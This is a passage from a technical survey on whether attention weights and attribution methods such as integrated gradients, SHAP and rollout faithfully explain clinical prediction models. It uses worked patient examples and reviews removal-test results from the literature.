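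But the requirements don't settle every case. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, which are 1 and 3 for one patient, and the reference value for both is zero. Integrated gradients attribute the whole output to the first number. Shapley values attribute half the output to each, and deletion gives each a score of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the first two answers "somewhat subjective". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that several proofs single out integrated gradients, but that each fixes the type of method and the path in advance.

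For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use a reference in which every word's vector is all zeros. They admit that this isn't a valid input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors. Developers of clinical models have adopted the same reference, though a record of zero vectors represents neither a healthy patient nor an empty chart. If the model assigns this reference a risk of 30%, the scores account for the difference between the patient's risk and 30%, so a display that omits this figure is hard to interpret. The points along the line are also artificial, since they contain events at half strength. Sundararajan and colleagues object that Shapley values depend on inputs unlike the training data, but their own method also depends on such inputs when it is applied to coded events.

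### Gradient-weighted attention

It is also possible to keep the attention weights and correct them. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, did this for transformers, mainly ones that process images and text. In a transformer that processes a single sequence, such as a patient record, the method works as follows:

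1. In each layer, multiply every attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight.
2. Set negative products to zero and average the rest over the layer's attention heads:

$$\bar{A} = \mathbb{E}_h\bigl[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\bigr]$$

3. Start with a matrix $R$ in which each position is relevant only to itself, and update it layer by layer:

$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$$

4. Take the row of $R$ for the position from which the model makes its prediction. It contains one score per event.

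An attention weight multiplies a vector, so the gradient in step 1 is large only if the output depends on what that vector contains. A heavily weighted event gets a low score if its vector barely affects the output. Step 3 traces information that passed through several positions before reaching the output. An earlier version by the same researchers used relevance scores passed backwards through the network instead of the raw weights.

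The method needs no reference input, which is an advantage for patient records. But it uses gradients at a single point, so it can miss an input whose effect has levelled off. It also discards negative products, so events that lowered the risk disappear, although a developer can recover some of them by running the method for the opposite outcome. Finally, it assumes that information moves between positions through attention, which is true of an ordinary transformer but, as Sundararajan and colleagues point out, not of a recurrent network with attention.

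### The same patient under each measure

The three-event patient from the first worked example shows how far these methods can differ. The table gives each method's results for the logit of 0.713. The calculations assume that an empty record has a logit of 0 and, for integrated gradients, that each hidden state is the event's own vector. The last column gives the results of applying steps 1 and 2 to the single attention layer.

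| Event | Attention weight | Deletion | Shapley value | Integrated gradients | Gradient-weighted attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin excision | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Heart valve disease | 0.25 | 0.74 | 1.69 | 1.20 | 0.73 |
| Anticoagulant | 0.67 | −1.61 | −1.04 | −0.59 | 0 |

Deleting the anticoagulant raises the predicted risk from 67% to 91%, and most of the attention it received moves to the valve disease. The anticoagulant therefore has a large influence, consistent with its weight, but it lowers the risk. A clinician who took the highlight as a reason for the high prediction would be wrong about the direction of the effect. Gradient-weighted attention misses this effect because it holds the other weights fixed and then discards the small negative product that remains.

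In this example, the first three methods at least agree on the direction of the two large effects, but such agreement isn't guaranteed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some are insensitive to the model's parameters, so they would produce much the same explanation for a different model.

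### Attribution in recent clinical models

Clinical researchers have begun to choose these methods over attention. In *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records*, Du, Adamek and colleagues (2026) apply integrated gradients to a transformer pretrained on about half of a database of 75 million patients. The model represents a laboratory result as the sum of two vectors, one for the test and one for the decile of the result. They compute the attribution on the sum, so a single score covers both the ordering of the test and its result. They use a record of zero vectors as the reference.

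Du and colleagues preferred integrated gradients to SHAP and deletion because it requires less computation. Deletion needs more runs as the record gets longer, whereas the number of steps in integrated gradients doesn't depend on the record's length. This practical reason has no bearing on which method is more faithful. They acknowledge that their validation is qualitative and that they did not formally test faithfulness.

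Their asthma study shows how hard the scores are to interpret even if they are calculated correctly. The same inhaler appears under several drug codes, so its effect is split among several entries in the ranking. Doctors order some blood tests mainly for inpatients, so a high score for such a test may reflect the patient's being in hospital and not the test result. Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease is among the strongest predictors of worsening asthma, which Du and colleagues find consistent with the medical literature. But their criteria exclude patients with evidence of that disease before the prediction date. The attribution may have exposed an error in patient selection, which anyone who checked only whether the ranking made medical sense would miss.

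In *X-FEMR*, Huang, Yin and colleagues (2026) indirectly explain CLMBR-T-Base, a 141-million-parameter foundation model for hospital records. They consider the usual attribution methods unstable on models of this kind, so they trained a much smaller transformer to reproduce CLMBR-T-Base's predictions of long hospital stays and transfers to intensive care, then applied SHAP to the smaller model.

This makes the calculation manageable, but the scores describe the substitute. They apply to the original only if both models base their predictions on the same events, and two models can make the same prediction from different events. The small transformer accepts at most 2,048 events, while the longest records in the study have 7,888. Huang and colleagues list the mismatch between the two models as a limitation, but they also treat it as reassuring when the substitute predicts as well as the original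 or better. A faithful substitute would reproduce the original's mistakes, so better performance is a sign that the two models differ. Huang and colleagues also measure what share of the highlighted events are on a list of accepted clinical predictors, which tests plausibility.

### Explaining with learned concepts

The methods described so far all score single events, but clinicians tend to think in patterns such as shock or respiratory failure, which involve several measurements over several hours. Yeo and colleagues try to explain predictions in those terms. They leave the clinical model unchanged and train a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild the model's hidden states from a small number of reusable components.

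They first arrange the model's hidden states for a 48-hour intensive-care stay in a grid, with one hidden state $H_{t,v}$ for each time $t$ and variable $v$. The autoencoder has 1,280 components, which they call concepts. The activity of concept $k$ at time $t$ is

$$A_k(t) = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_v O_{t,v}\, W_{k,v}\,(H_{t,v} \cdot d_k) + b_k\Bigr)$$

$O_{t,v}$ is 1 if someone measured variable $v$ at time $t$ and 0 otherwise. The weights $W_{k,v}$ are zero for most variables, so each concept involves only a few. The vector $d_k$ specifies what the concept responds to in the hidden states, and $b_k$ is a constant.

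Each concept also has four time windows, the "islands" of the title. An island is a bell curve with a centre $\mu$ and a width $\sigma$ that the network computes for each patient:

$$g(t) = \exp\left(-\frac{(t-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The autoencoder keeps 128 of the 5,120 islands for each patient and must rebuild the hidden states from the concepts' activity inside them. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and discourages both concepts that mix organ systems and windows that cover the whole stay. The resulting dictionary applies to all patients and has entries for concepts such as shock requiring drugs to maintain blood pressure. A language model then names each concept from the records of the patients in whom it was most active.

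The dictionary describes what the clinical model represents, but a model can represent a condition without using it for a given prediction. Yeo and colleagues therefore train a separate selector, with the dictionary frozen, to pick the islands behind each prediction. Its training minimises a weighted sum of two terms:

$$(z_{\text{keep}} - z)^2 \quad \text{and} \quad \max\bigl(0,\ \delta - c\,(z_{\text{full}} - z_{\text{drop}})\bigr)$$

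Here $z$ is the clinical model's own logit, and the other three are its logits when it receives only the selected islands, all islands, or only the unselected ones. The sign $c$ is +1 if the model predicts the outcome and −1 if it doesn't. The first term requires the selected islands to reproduce the prediction on their own. The second requires the prediction to weaken by at least $\delta$ without those islands.

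The selector scores the islands and passes the scores through a softmax, so it closely resembles an attention layer over concepts. But it is trained to find components whose removal changes the output, while an ordinary attention layer is trained only to make predictions accurate. This is a much better basis for calling those components the reason for a prediction.

Mixing is still a problem for this method. The hidden state in the creatinine row may contain information about blood pressure, in which case the concept lists the wrong variable. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs hidden states that stay reasonably close to their own variables, and that not every layer of every model provides them. The rebuilt hidden states are also approximate, so the explanation omits anything lost in rebuilding. A language model names each concept, and its interpretation may be tidier than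 the pattern the clinical model responds to.

### Validation instead of explanation

Some critics doubt that any of these methods should influence a decision about a patient. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that, for individual patients, current methods are unlikely to fulfil the usual promises of earning clinicians' trust, making decisions transparent and reducing bias. They would rely instead on rigorous validation on new patients from both the same hospital and elsewhere, and they caution against requiring explanations for clinical use.

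The weaknesses of explanation methods support this view. A doctor can't tell from a high score for creatinine whether the model responded to the value or to the fact that someone ordered the test. The doctor also can't tell whether a given explanation is misleading, because each method fails on some records and the display looks the same when it does. Validation at least measures how often the model is wrong. *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, a 2021 article in *Science*, reaches a similar conclusion about regulation. It cautions that a rule requiring explanations would in effect require after-the-fact methods of this kind, since many approved medical devices already use models that nobody can interpret directly. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports Ghassemi's view that doctors mainly need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because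 it learned from a different population.

This criticism concerns decisions about individual patients and doesn't rule out developers using attribution to find faults. Sundararajan and colleagues, for example, applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts how molecules behave. Several atoms got identical scores despite having different neighbours, which led them to a flaw in the network's design. A developer can spend weeks investigating an odd result and discard it if it reveals no fault, which a doctor with a patient waiting can't do.

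A hospital could also choose a model that needs no separate explanation. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote discusses this option, called interpretability by design, and reliance on proven reliability as alternatives to the dominant approach of explaining opaque models. RETAIN is partly interpretable by design, because its formula gives exact contributions once the attention weights are fixed.

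Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply to the critics in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. They accept that some concerns about the methods are valid, but argue that clinical validation alone can't prevent people from losing control of these systems and that explanation remains the main protection. They have a point, because validation gives error rates for groups of past patients. If a nurse enters a pressure-sore score in the wrong chart and the predicted risk of death jumps, no earlier trial will reveal the mistake, but an accurate attribution would highlight the entry.

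The reply holds only if the attribution is accurate. If the attribution pointed to a plausible laboratory value instead, the doctor would have less reason to look for the misplaced entry than with no explanation. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, likewise warn that a persuasive explanation can still provide little evidence that a prediction is dependable. Cinà and colleagues are right that validation leaves a gap, but an attribution method can fill it only if it has passed tests on the model and the kind of patient in question.

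## Does the weight on an event measure that event's influence?

In most clinical models, the attention weight on an event does not measure that event's influence, because the weight is only one of the numbers that determine how much the prediction depends on the event. The event's hidden state may include information from other events, add little to the weighted average or lower the predicted risk, and the event may also change the weights on other events. How much each of these matters depends on the model's design.

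### Hidden states that contain other events

Many clinical models place an attention layer on top of a recurrent network. One common kind, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), keeps a memory vector $m_t$ and updates it at every visit:

$$m_t = f_t \odot m_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{m}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(m_t)$$

The forget gate $f_t$ holds values between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old memory is kept. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new content $\tilde{m}_t$ enters, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory reaches the hidden state $h_t$. If the forget gate stays at 0.95 for ten visits, 60% of the content written to memory at the first visit remains, compared with 0.1% if it stays at 0.5. An attention layer can therefore put all its weight on the last visit while the prediction depends on information from the first.

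*Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2019) shows how far back this memory can reach. Its experiments used artificial series of 100 time steps, with the only useful signal in a known stretch. When the signal lay between steps 30 and 70, an LSTM without attention classified 98.6% of the series correctly from its last hidden state, which must have carried information from at least 30 steps earlier. When the signal lay in the first 30 steps, accuracy fell to 53.4%, barely better than guessing. Adding an attention layer over the hidden states raised that accuracy to 100%.

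Ismail and colleagues mainly studied gradients, which were a poor guide to what the plain LSTM had used. In the network with 98.6% accuracy, the gradient map had an overlap of 0.000 with the steps that held the signal. The measure is harsh, since the best method in that test reached only 0.124, but the gradient map clearly failed. To reach an early step, the gradient has to pass back through every later forget gate, and it shrinks on the way. They found the same problem in brain scans of people who performed a task and then rested. Predictions from the rest-period scans alone were no better than chance, yet more than 70% of the features with the largest gradients came from that period.

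Gradients are therefore an unreliable standard for judging explanations of a plain recurrent network. Jain and Wallace's networks were less prone to this problem because an attention layer gives every position a direct route to the output.

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) measured how much BERT, an early 12-layer transformer for text, mixes its inputs. The paper used gradients to estimate what share of each hidden state came from each input token. The median share from the token at the same position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other token contributed more than the position's own token in 30% of cases.

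The texts averaged 58 tokens, so a share of 10.7% is still about six times an equal share. Brunner and colleagues also recovered the original token from 93% of last-layer hidden states. A hidden state can therefore be recognisable as "anticoagulant" even if most of its content comes from the rest of the record. Most of the content from elsewhere in the text came from nearby words. If clinical transformers behave similarly, a highlight would identify the right part of an admission more reliably than the right event.

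### Large weights on short vectors

In a transformer, each attention head multiplies each event's transformed vector by that event's attention weight and adds up the results. A large weight on a very short vector therefore adds almost nothing. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) examined how often this happens in BERT by comparing each attention weight with the length of the vector it multiplied, using 992 passages from Wikipedia.

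| Token | Rank correlation between weight and vector length |
|---|---|
| Marker that separates two paragraphs | −0.69 |
| Marker at the start of the text | −0.34 |
| Commas and full stops | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

The separating marker often received very large weights but contributed little, because its vectors were short. A head's weights have to sum to 1 even when no token is useful to it, and BERT seems to put the surplus on this marker. Some tokens in patient records could serve the same purpose, such as those ETHOS uses for the time between events. If a clinical display highlights such a token, the weight may mean that the head collected almost no information.

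Weight is a better guide to influence for other tokens. Their weights and vector lengths were almost unrelated, and across all tokens the length typically varied by only about 22% around a head's average. A token with twice the weight of another ordinary token will therefore usually add the longer weighted vector. But in the most uneven head, the longest vector was 13 times the shortest. Common words also tended to have shorter vectors but not lower weights, so a display of weights could overstate the influence of a routine order that appears in every admission.

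Kobayashi and colleagues also tested their measure on translation, the task that gave rise to attention displays. The correct word matches are known there, and in a German-to-English transformer, weights multiplied by vector lengths matched German words to English ones more accurately than the weights alone did. The weight was therefore an incomplete measure even for translation.

Brunner and colleagues approached the same problem by removing the part of the attention weights that cannot affect a head's output. In BERT's middle layers, the peak on the separating marker disappeared. The difference between the raw and corrected weights grew with the length of the text, so raw weights may be especially misleading in displays of long patient records.

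A vector's length still doesn't measure its effect on the prediction, because a long vector can point in a direction that doesn't affect the output. The "value" in the three-event example, $\theta \cdot h_t$, depends on both length and direction, and it can be negative.

### Weights without a sign

A display of attention weights gives the same colour to a normal scan that lowers the predicted risk and a tumour that raises it. By contrast, attribution methods usually use one colour for inputs that support the output and another for inputs that suppress it, as Jin and colleagues note.

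Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often the input with the largest weight actually lowers the model's confidence in its answer. They removed or masked that input and counted a violation if the model became more confident in its original answer. The table shows the share of violations for business reviews, news articles and questions about images.

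| Explanation | Reviews | News | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

Liu and colleagues mainly blame the attention weights' lack of a sign, but their results suggest that the weights also often selected the wrong input. Multiplying the weights by the sign of the gradient keeps the same input at the top and changes only its direction, and this removed between a third and a half of the violations. Multiplying by the size of the gradient gives no direction, yet it removed at least as many because it often put a different input at the top.

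The test counts any gain in confidence as a violation, however small, so some of these cases may be trivial. Violations became more common as the researchers added layers to the networks, for nearly every method tested. None of the data was clinical. But medical records contain many events that could lower a predicted risk, such as normal results and effective treatments, so there is no reason to expect fewer violations in clinical displays.

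### How one event changes the weights of the others

Because the weights sum to 1, every event takes attention away from the rest. The effect of removing an event has a simple formula if each hidden state depends only on its own event. Write $u_i = \theta \cdot h_i$ for the value of event $i$, and $\bar{u} = z - b$ for the weighted average of all the values. After the removal, the remaining weights grow by a factor of $1/(1-\alpha_i)$, and the change in the logit is

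$$z - z_{\setminus i} = \frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,(u_i - \bar{u})$$

An event's influence depends on how far its value lies from the average. Removing an event whose value equals the average won't change the prediction, whatever its weight.

In the three-event example, the attention-weighted average value is 0.713 and the anticoagulant's value is −0.1. Removing the anticoagulant raises the weight of the valve disease from 0.245 to 0.731 and that of the skin excision from 0.090 to 0.269. The logit becomes $0.731 \times 3.0 + 0.269 \times 0.5 = 2.33$, which gives the 91% risk from the earlier deletion test. If the valve disease is removed instead, most of the attention goes to the anticoagulant, and the logit falls to −0.03 and the risk to 49%.

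The table compares these results with each event's contribution when the weights stay fixed. The fourth column gives the risk a reader would expect after subtracting that contribution from the logit.

| Event | Weight | Contribution with weights fixed | Expected risk without the event | Actual risk without the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin excision | 0.090 | 0.045 | 66% | 68% |
| Heart valve disease | 0.245 | 0.734 | 49% | 49% |
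| Anticoagulant | 0.665 | −0.067 | 69% | 91% |

These three measures are all reasonable, but they give different results for the anticoagulant. It has the largest weight, its fixed-weight contribution is close to zero, and removing it changes the predicted risk more than removing either of the other events. It lowers the predicted risk mainly by reducing the attention weight on the valve disease. The fixed-weight contribution omits this effect, although it is accurate for the valve disease.

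This effect is smaller in a long record if no event dominates. Removing an event with a weight of 0.05 raises the other weights by only about 5%. However, that calculation assumes that the other scores and hidden states stay the same. In a recurrent network or a transformer, removing one event can change all of them, so measuring the effect of the removal requires running the model again without that event.

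### The limit of RETAIN's formula

RETAIN avoids mixed vectors and gives each contribution a sign. But Choi and colleagues hold $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fixed, so their contributions correspond to the third column of the table above, not the last.

In the earlier RETAIN example, the patient's risk was 34% and the anticoagulant contributed −0.184 to the logit, so the formula suggests that the risk would be 38% without it.

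Now suppose the drug code was partly responsible for the later visit's high weight, and removing it changes the visit weights from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.4 and 0.6. If $\beta$ stays the same, the skin excision contributes $0.4 \times 0.20 = 0.08$ and the valve disease $0.6 \times 2.45 = 1.47$. With the bias of −2.5, the logit is −0.95 and the risk is 28%. By the formula, the drug appears slightly protective, but removing it lowers the predicted risk.

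A related problem is that the formula divides the whole logit among the codes, so any effect of the order of visits is counted as part of some code's contribution. A doctor could read that a diagnosis contributed 1.96 when much of that figure came from the diagnosis coming after another one.

*Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2020) describes a more general version of this, called the combinatorial shortcut, in which the weights themselves carry information that later layers use.

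### Several layers and heads

A transformer computes many attention weights for each event. BERT, for example, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it computes 144 weights between any two positions. A developer who wants one number has to combine these weights, and the result depends on how they are combined. In a film review that *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* uses as an example, the average and the maximum over the heads both ranked "popular" first, but neither LIME nor any of the gradient methods did.

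Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a method called attention rollout to trace information back through the layers. A transformer layer adds its attention output to the vector that was already at each position. Rollout represents this by averaging the attention matrix $W$, itself an average over heads, with the identity matrix $I$, and then multiplying the results for all $L$ layers:

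$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

Multiplying the layers' attention matrices adds up every path from an input to a final position, as *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) shows for a small network. Suppose a two-layer model makes its prediction from the anticoagulant's position. In the second layer, this position gives 0.9 of its attention to itself and 0.1 to the valve disease. In the first layer, it gives 0.2 to itself and 0.8 to the valve disease, while the valve disease's position attends only to itself.

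Averaging with the identity matrix gives second-layer weights of 0.95 and 0.05 and first-layer weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The anticoagulant's rollout score is $0.95 \times 0.6 = 0.57$, and the valve disease's is $0.95 \times 0.4 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.43$. A display of the last layer alone would have shown 0.9 for the anticoagulant and 0.1 for the valve disease.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicted whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time, measured how much the prediction changed, and compared the ranking of words by that change with their ranking by attention. They also tested attention flow, which treats attention weights as pipe capacities and computes how much could flow from each word to the output. The table gives the average rank correlations over 2,000 sentences.

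| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Rollout was far better than raw attention from the last layer, which feeds the prediction. But raw attention from the first layer did almost as well as rollout and needs no extra calculation. This fits the mixing explanation, because the first layer is the only one whose weights apply to vectors that each represent one word.

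The advantage of rollout and attention flow over raw attention nearly disappeared in a test on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT that the researchers had adapted to judge whether film reviews were positive. In the last layer, the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for attention flow. A hospital that used rollout on a pretrained clinical transformer would have little reason to expect the larger advantage from the earlier test rather than the small one found here.

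Rollout has several weaknesses that could explain this. It assumes that half of each position's content always comes from the layer below, and it ignores the lengths and directions of the actual vectors. It therefore has the problems that Kobayashi and colleagues found, and it can't show whether an influence is positive or negative. In one sentence about an "article" on "systems", rollout and attention flow gave high scores to the subject, which determines the verb's form, and to the plural noun that could have misled the model. Abnar and Zuidema also warn that both methods favour early tokens in models where each position can draw only on earlier ones. In a clinical model of that kind, the oldest events would look too important.

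In an earlier paper, *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), Chefer and colleagues objected that nobody had tested rollout or flow against judgements of relevance made independently of the network. The objection would be fair if the aim were to test plausibility, but a test of faithfulness has to involve the network. Chefer and colleagues left attention flow out of their own experiments because it was too slow. Its computing time can grow with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so a record ten times as long could take 10,000 times as long to process.

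Newer work tries to simplify the network instead of summarising its weights. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* traces how a language model with sparse attention links "large" to its opposite, "small". Five attention components in the late layers carried 80% of the direct influence between the two words, whereas the same analysis of the original model produced a much more complicated picture. The researchers still needed attribution scores to find those five components, because the attention weights alone would not have identified them.

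### When weight does track influence

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, by Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, derives exact conditions for a transformer with one attention layer and a linear output. The earlier formula for gradients held the attention weights fixed, and theirs lets them respond. For the simple attention layer in the three-event example, the same derivation gives

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial h_t} = \alpha_t\,\bigl[\theta + (u_t - \bar{u})\,w\bigr]$$

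The first term in the brackets is the effect of changing the event's vector with its weight held fixed. The second is the effect of changing the weights, which depends on how far the event's value lies from the average, as in the removal formula. The factor $\alpha_t$ still multiplies both terms.

When all events have the same value, attention and gradients agree perfectly, because the second term is zero and the gradient is proportional to the weight. The fixed-weight contributions are also proportional to the weights. But removing any single event doesn't change the prediction, because the average of the remaining values is the same. Attention and gradients can therefore agree strongly on a record in which no single event is needed.

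Lopardo and colleagues also worked out what LIME reports for this kind of model. LIME replaces random sets of words with a placeholder and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. For one attention head, the score of a word at position $t$ is approximately

$$\tfrac{3}{2}\,(\alpha_t u_t - \alpha'_t u'_t)$$

where $\alpha'_t$ and $u'_t$ are the weight and value that the placeholder would have there. If the placeholder is neutral, LIME ranks words by their fixed-weight contributions. The proof assumes that the text fills a small part of the model's input window and that the padding after it also receives attention. Replacing words then hardly affects the other weights, so the result wouldn't hold for the three-event patient.

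Taken together, the formulas give the conditions under which ranking events by weight also ranks them by their contributions:

- Each weighted vector represents only its own event.
- The events' values have the same sign and similar sizes.
- The model has one attention head, or an event's value is similar in every head.
- No later layer amplifies some events and suppresses others.

Ranking events by attention weight predicts the effect of removing one only if the values of the events being compared are also about equally far from the average. This can happen among a few decisive events in a record where every other event has a value near zero, as was nearly the case in the diabetes task.

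RETAIN and the sepsis model by Rosnati and Fortuin meet only some of these conditions. They keep events separate and have a linear output, but their values can differ in size and sign. Attention over recurrent hidden states usually fails the first condition, and a transformer with many layers can fail all of them.

Weights that fail the conditions can still be useful. Lopardo and colleagues trained a transformer with six layers and six heads on film reviews and compared its average first-layer attention with LIME scores on one negative review. The correlation was −0.424, but it rose to 0.672 when they ignored the signs of the LIME scores. In that review, the weights gave a fair idea of which words mattered, but not whether each word made the review seem more positive or more negative. One review isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

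## Does removing highlighted events change the prediction?

If a prediction depends on the highlighted events, it should change when someone removes them and runs the model again. Removing the events with the largest attention weights usually changes a clinical model's prediction more than removing events at random. How attention compares with integrated gradients on this test depends on the model and on what replaces the removed events.

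### How researchers score a removal test

Recent clinical studies use two scores from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a collection of language tasks for testing explanations. Let $x$ be the record, $r$ the highlighted events, and $p$ the model's probability for the outcome it originally predicted.

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

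Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's confidence drops when the highlighted events are removed, so a higher score is better. Sufficiency measures how much it drops when the model receives only those events, so a lower score is better.

Both scores depend on how many events count as highlighted. To avoid choosing one number, researchers remove larger and larger groups from the top of the ranking and average the results. This average is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

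$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K+1} \sum_{k=0}^{K} \bigl[p(x) - p(x \setminus r_k)\bigr]$$

Here $r_0$ is empty and each later $r_k$ is larger than the one before. DeYoung and colleagues used the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

The three-event patient from the earlier sections had a predicted heart failure risk of 67%. The table compares removing this patient's events in order of attention weight with removing them in order of Shapley value.

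| Order of removal | Loss after one event | Loss after two events | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention: anticoagulant, valve disease | −0.240 | 0.049 | −0.064 |
| Shapley: valve disease, skin excision | 0.178 | 0.196 | 0.125 |

Attention has a negative AOPC because its top event, the anticoagulant, lowers the predicted risk. AOPC therefore tests whether the top events are reasons for the prediction, which is what a clinician would assume about highlighted events. Sufficiency leads to the same conclusion, because the model predicts a risk of 48% from the anticoagulant alone and 95% from the valve disease alone.

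### Removing attention weights from text classifiers

Serrano and Smith (2019) ran the first systematic removal test of attention in *Is Attention Interpretable?* They trained networks to sort questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten possible answers. They then set selected attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and ran the output layer again.

This procedure removes a hidden state rather than a word, so any information about the word that the encoder has copied to other positions remains. Serrano and Smith chose this as the minimum standard that attention might be expected to meet. If attention weights can't rank the importance of the hidden states they multiply, they are unlikely to rank the importance of the original events.

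In one experiment, Serrano and Smith removed either the sentence with the largest weight or a random sentence. The top sentence nearly always had the larger effect on the output. In the topic task, removing it changed the network's answer for 9.2% of questions, compared with 1.8% for a random sentence. But across the four datasets, the answer stayed the same in 86% to 91% of texts, even though these networks typically weighed ten or fewer sentences. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences often indicate the topic, so no single one is needed. Similarly, if a patient's record mentions heart failure in six places, no single mention would be needed.

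They also removed hidden states in ranked order, starting from the top, until the answer changed. A good ranking should change the answer after few removals. They compared ranking by attention with ranking by gradient, which measures how sensitive the network's decision was to each attention weight. In all 16 networks with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. In ten of the 16, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals in more than half of all texts.

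This is stronger evidence than the rank correlations in Jain and Wallace's study, which meant little unless the reader trusted gradients. Here the gradient ranking is used only to find a smaller set of hidden states whose removal changes the answer, and running the network without them shows whether the answer changes.

The number of removals needed to change the prediction depended heavily on the encoder. In recurrent networks that weighted individual words, the prediction often changed only after a large share of the hundreds of hidden states had been removed. Networks whose encoder combined only neighbouring words needed far fewer removals, and those with no encoder needed fewer still. Without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This fits the mixing explanation and suggests that attention will do poorly in removal tests on ordinary recurrent models.

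DeYoung and colleagues removed the words themselves. On film reviews, which their network classified very well, AOPC was 0.129 for words chosen by attention, 0.142 for gradients, 0.187 for LIME and 0.058 for words chosen at random. On a task of checking claims against source texts, it was 0.037 for attention, 0.034 for random choice and 0.212 for LIME.

Their results on reports of clinical trials show that attention can be plausible without being faithful. The network had to judge whether a treatment had raised or lowered an outcome. The attention weights' agreement with the passages that people had marked as evidence was 0.506 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 for random choice. Yet removing the heavily weighted words had no more effect than removing random ones, with scores of −0.002 and −0.001. The network was poor at its task, so there may have been little to explain. Still,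 a doctor who looked at its highlights would have seen many of the sentences that people had marked as evidence.

### Gradient-weighted attention on hospital records

Two studies from 2026 applied these scores to clinical sequence models. In March, Fan, Wu and colleagues published *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*. They used diagnosis codes and laboratory results from MIMIC-IV to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. For each task, they trained a transformer, a recurrent model called StageNet, and a version of StageNet with an added attention layer.

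The researchers tested six attribution methods on about 1,000 randomly selected samples. Four appeared in earlier sections: gradient-weighted attention, integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME. The other two are DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference input back through the network layer by layer, and GIM, which adjusts gradients to account for how attention weights shift when an input changes. The researchers scored each method by multiplying comprehensiveness by one minus sufficiency, then counted how often it beat the others across the nine pairs of model and task. Gradient-weighted attention needs an attention layer, so it could be tested on only six pairs.

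| Method | Beat random choice | Beat integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | |
| SHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

The most useful finding for a hospital is probably that half the methods sometimes did worse than random highlighting. DeepLIFT did worse than random three times, all on models with attention. LIME did well on DeYoung and colleagues' language tasks but was the weakest method here, so good results on text don't reliably predict performance on patient records.

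The lead of gradient-weighted attention over integrated gradients is less secure, and it is safer to say that the two methods were about equally faithful. A fair coin would land heads at least four times in six tosses about a third of the time, and a count of wins does not show the size of each win. One of the six pairs also involved a transformer that predicted length of stay with only 24% accuracy, less than half that of the other models.

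The methods differ much more clearly in speed. Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining all 137,778 predictions of death would take 300 hours with SHAP and 64 hours with LIME. Integrated gradients took 36% less time than LIME, which implies about 41 hours. Gradient-weighted attention was roughly 15 times faster than integrated gradients, which implies under three hours.

The paper on the modified StageNet recommends adding attention layers to recurrent models because this version predicted about as well as the original. That was true on most measures, but for ketoacidosis the F1 score fell from 0.168 to 0.057 with attention, although the area under the precision–recall curve barely changed.

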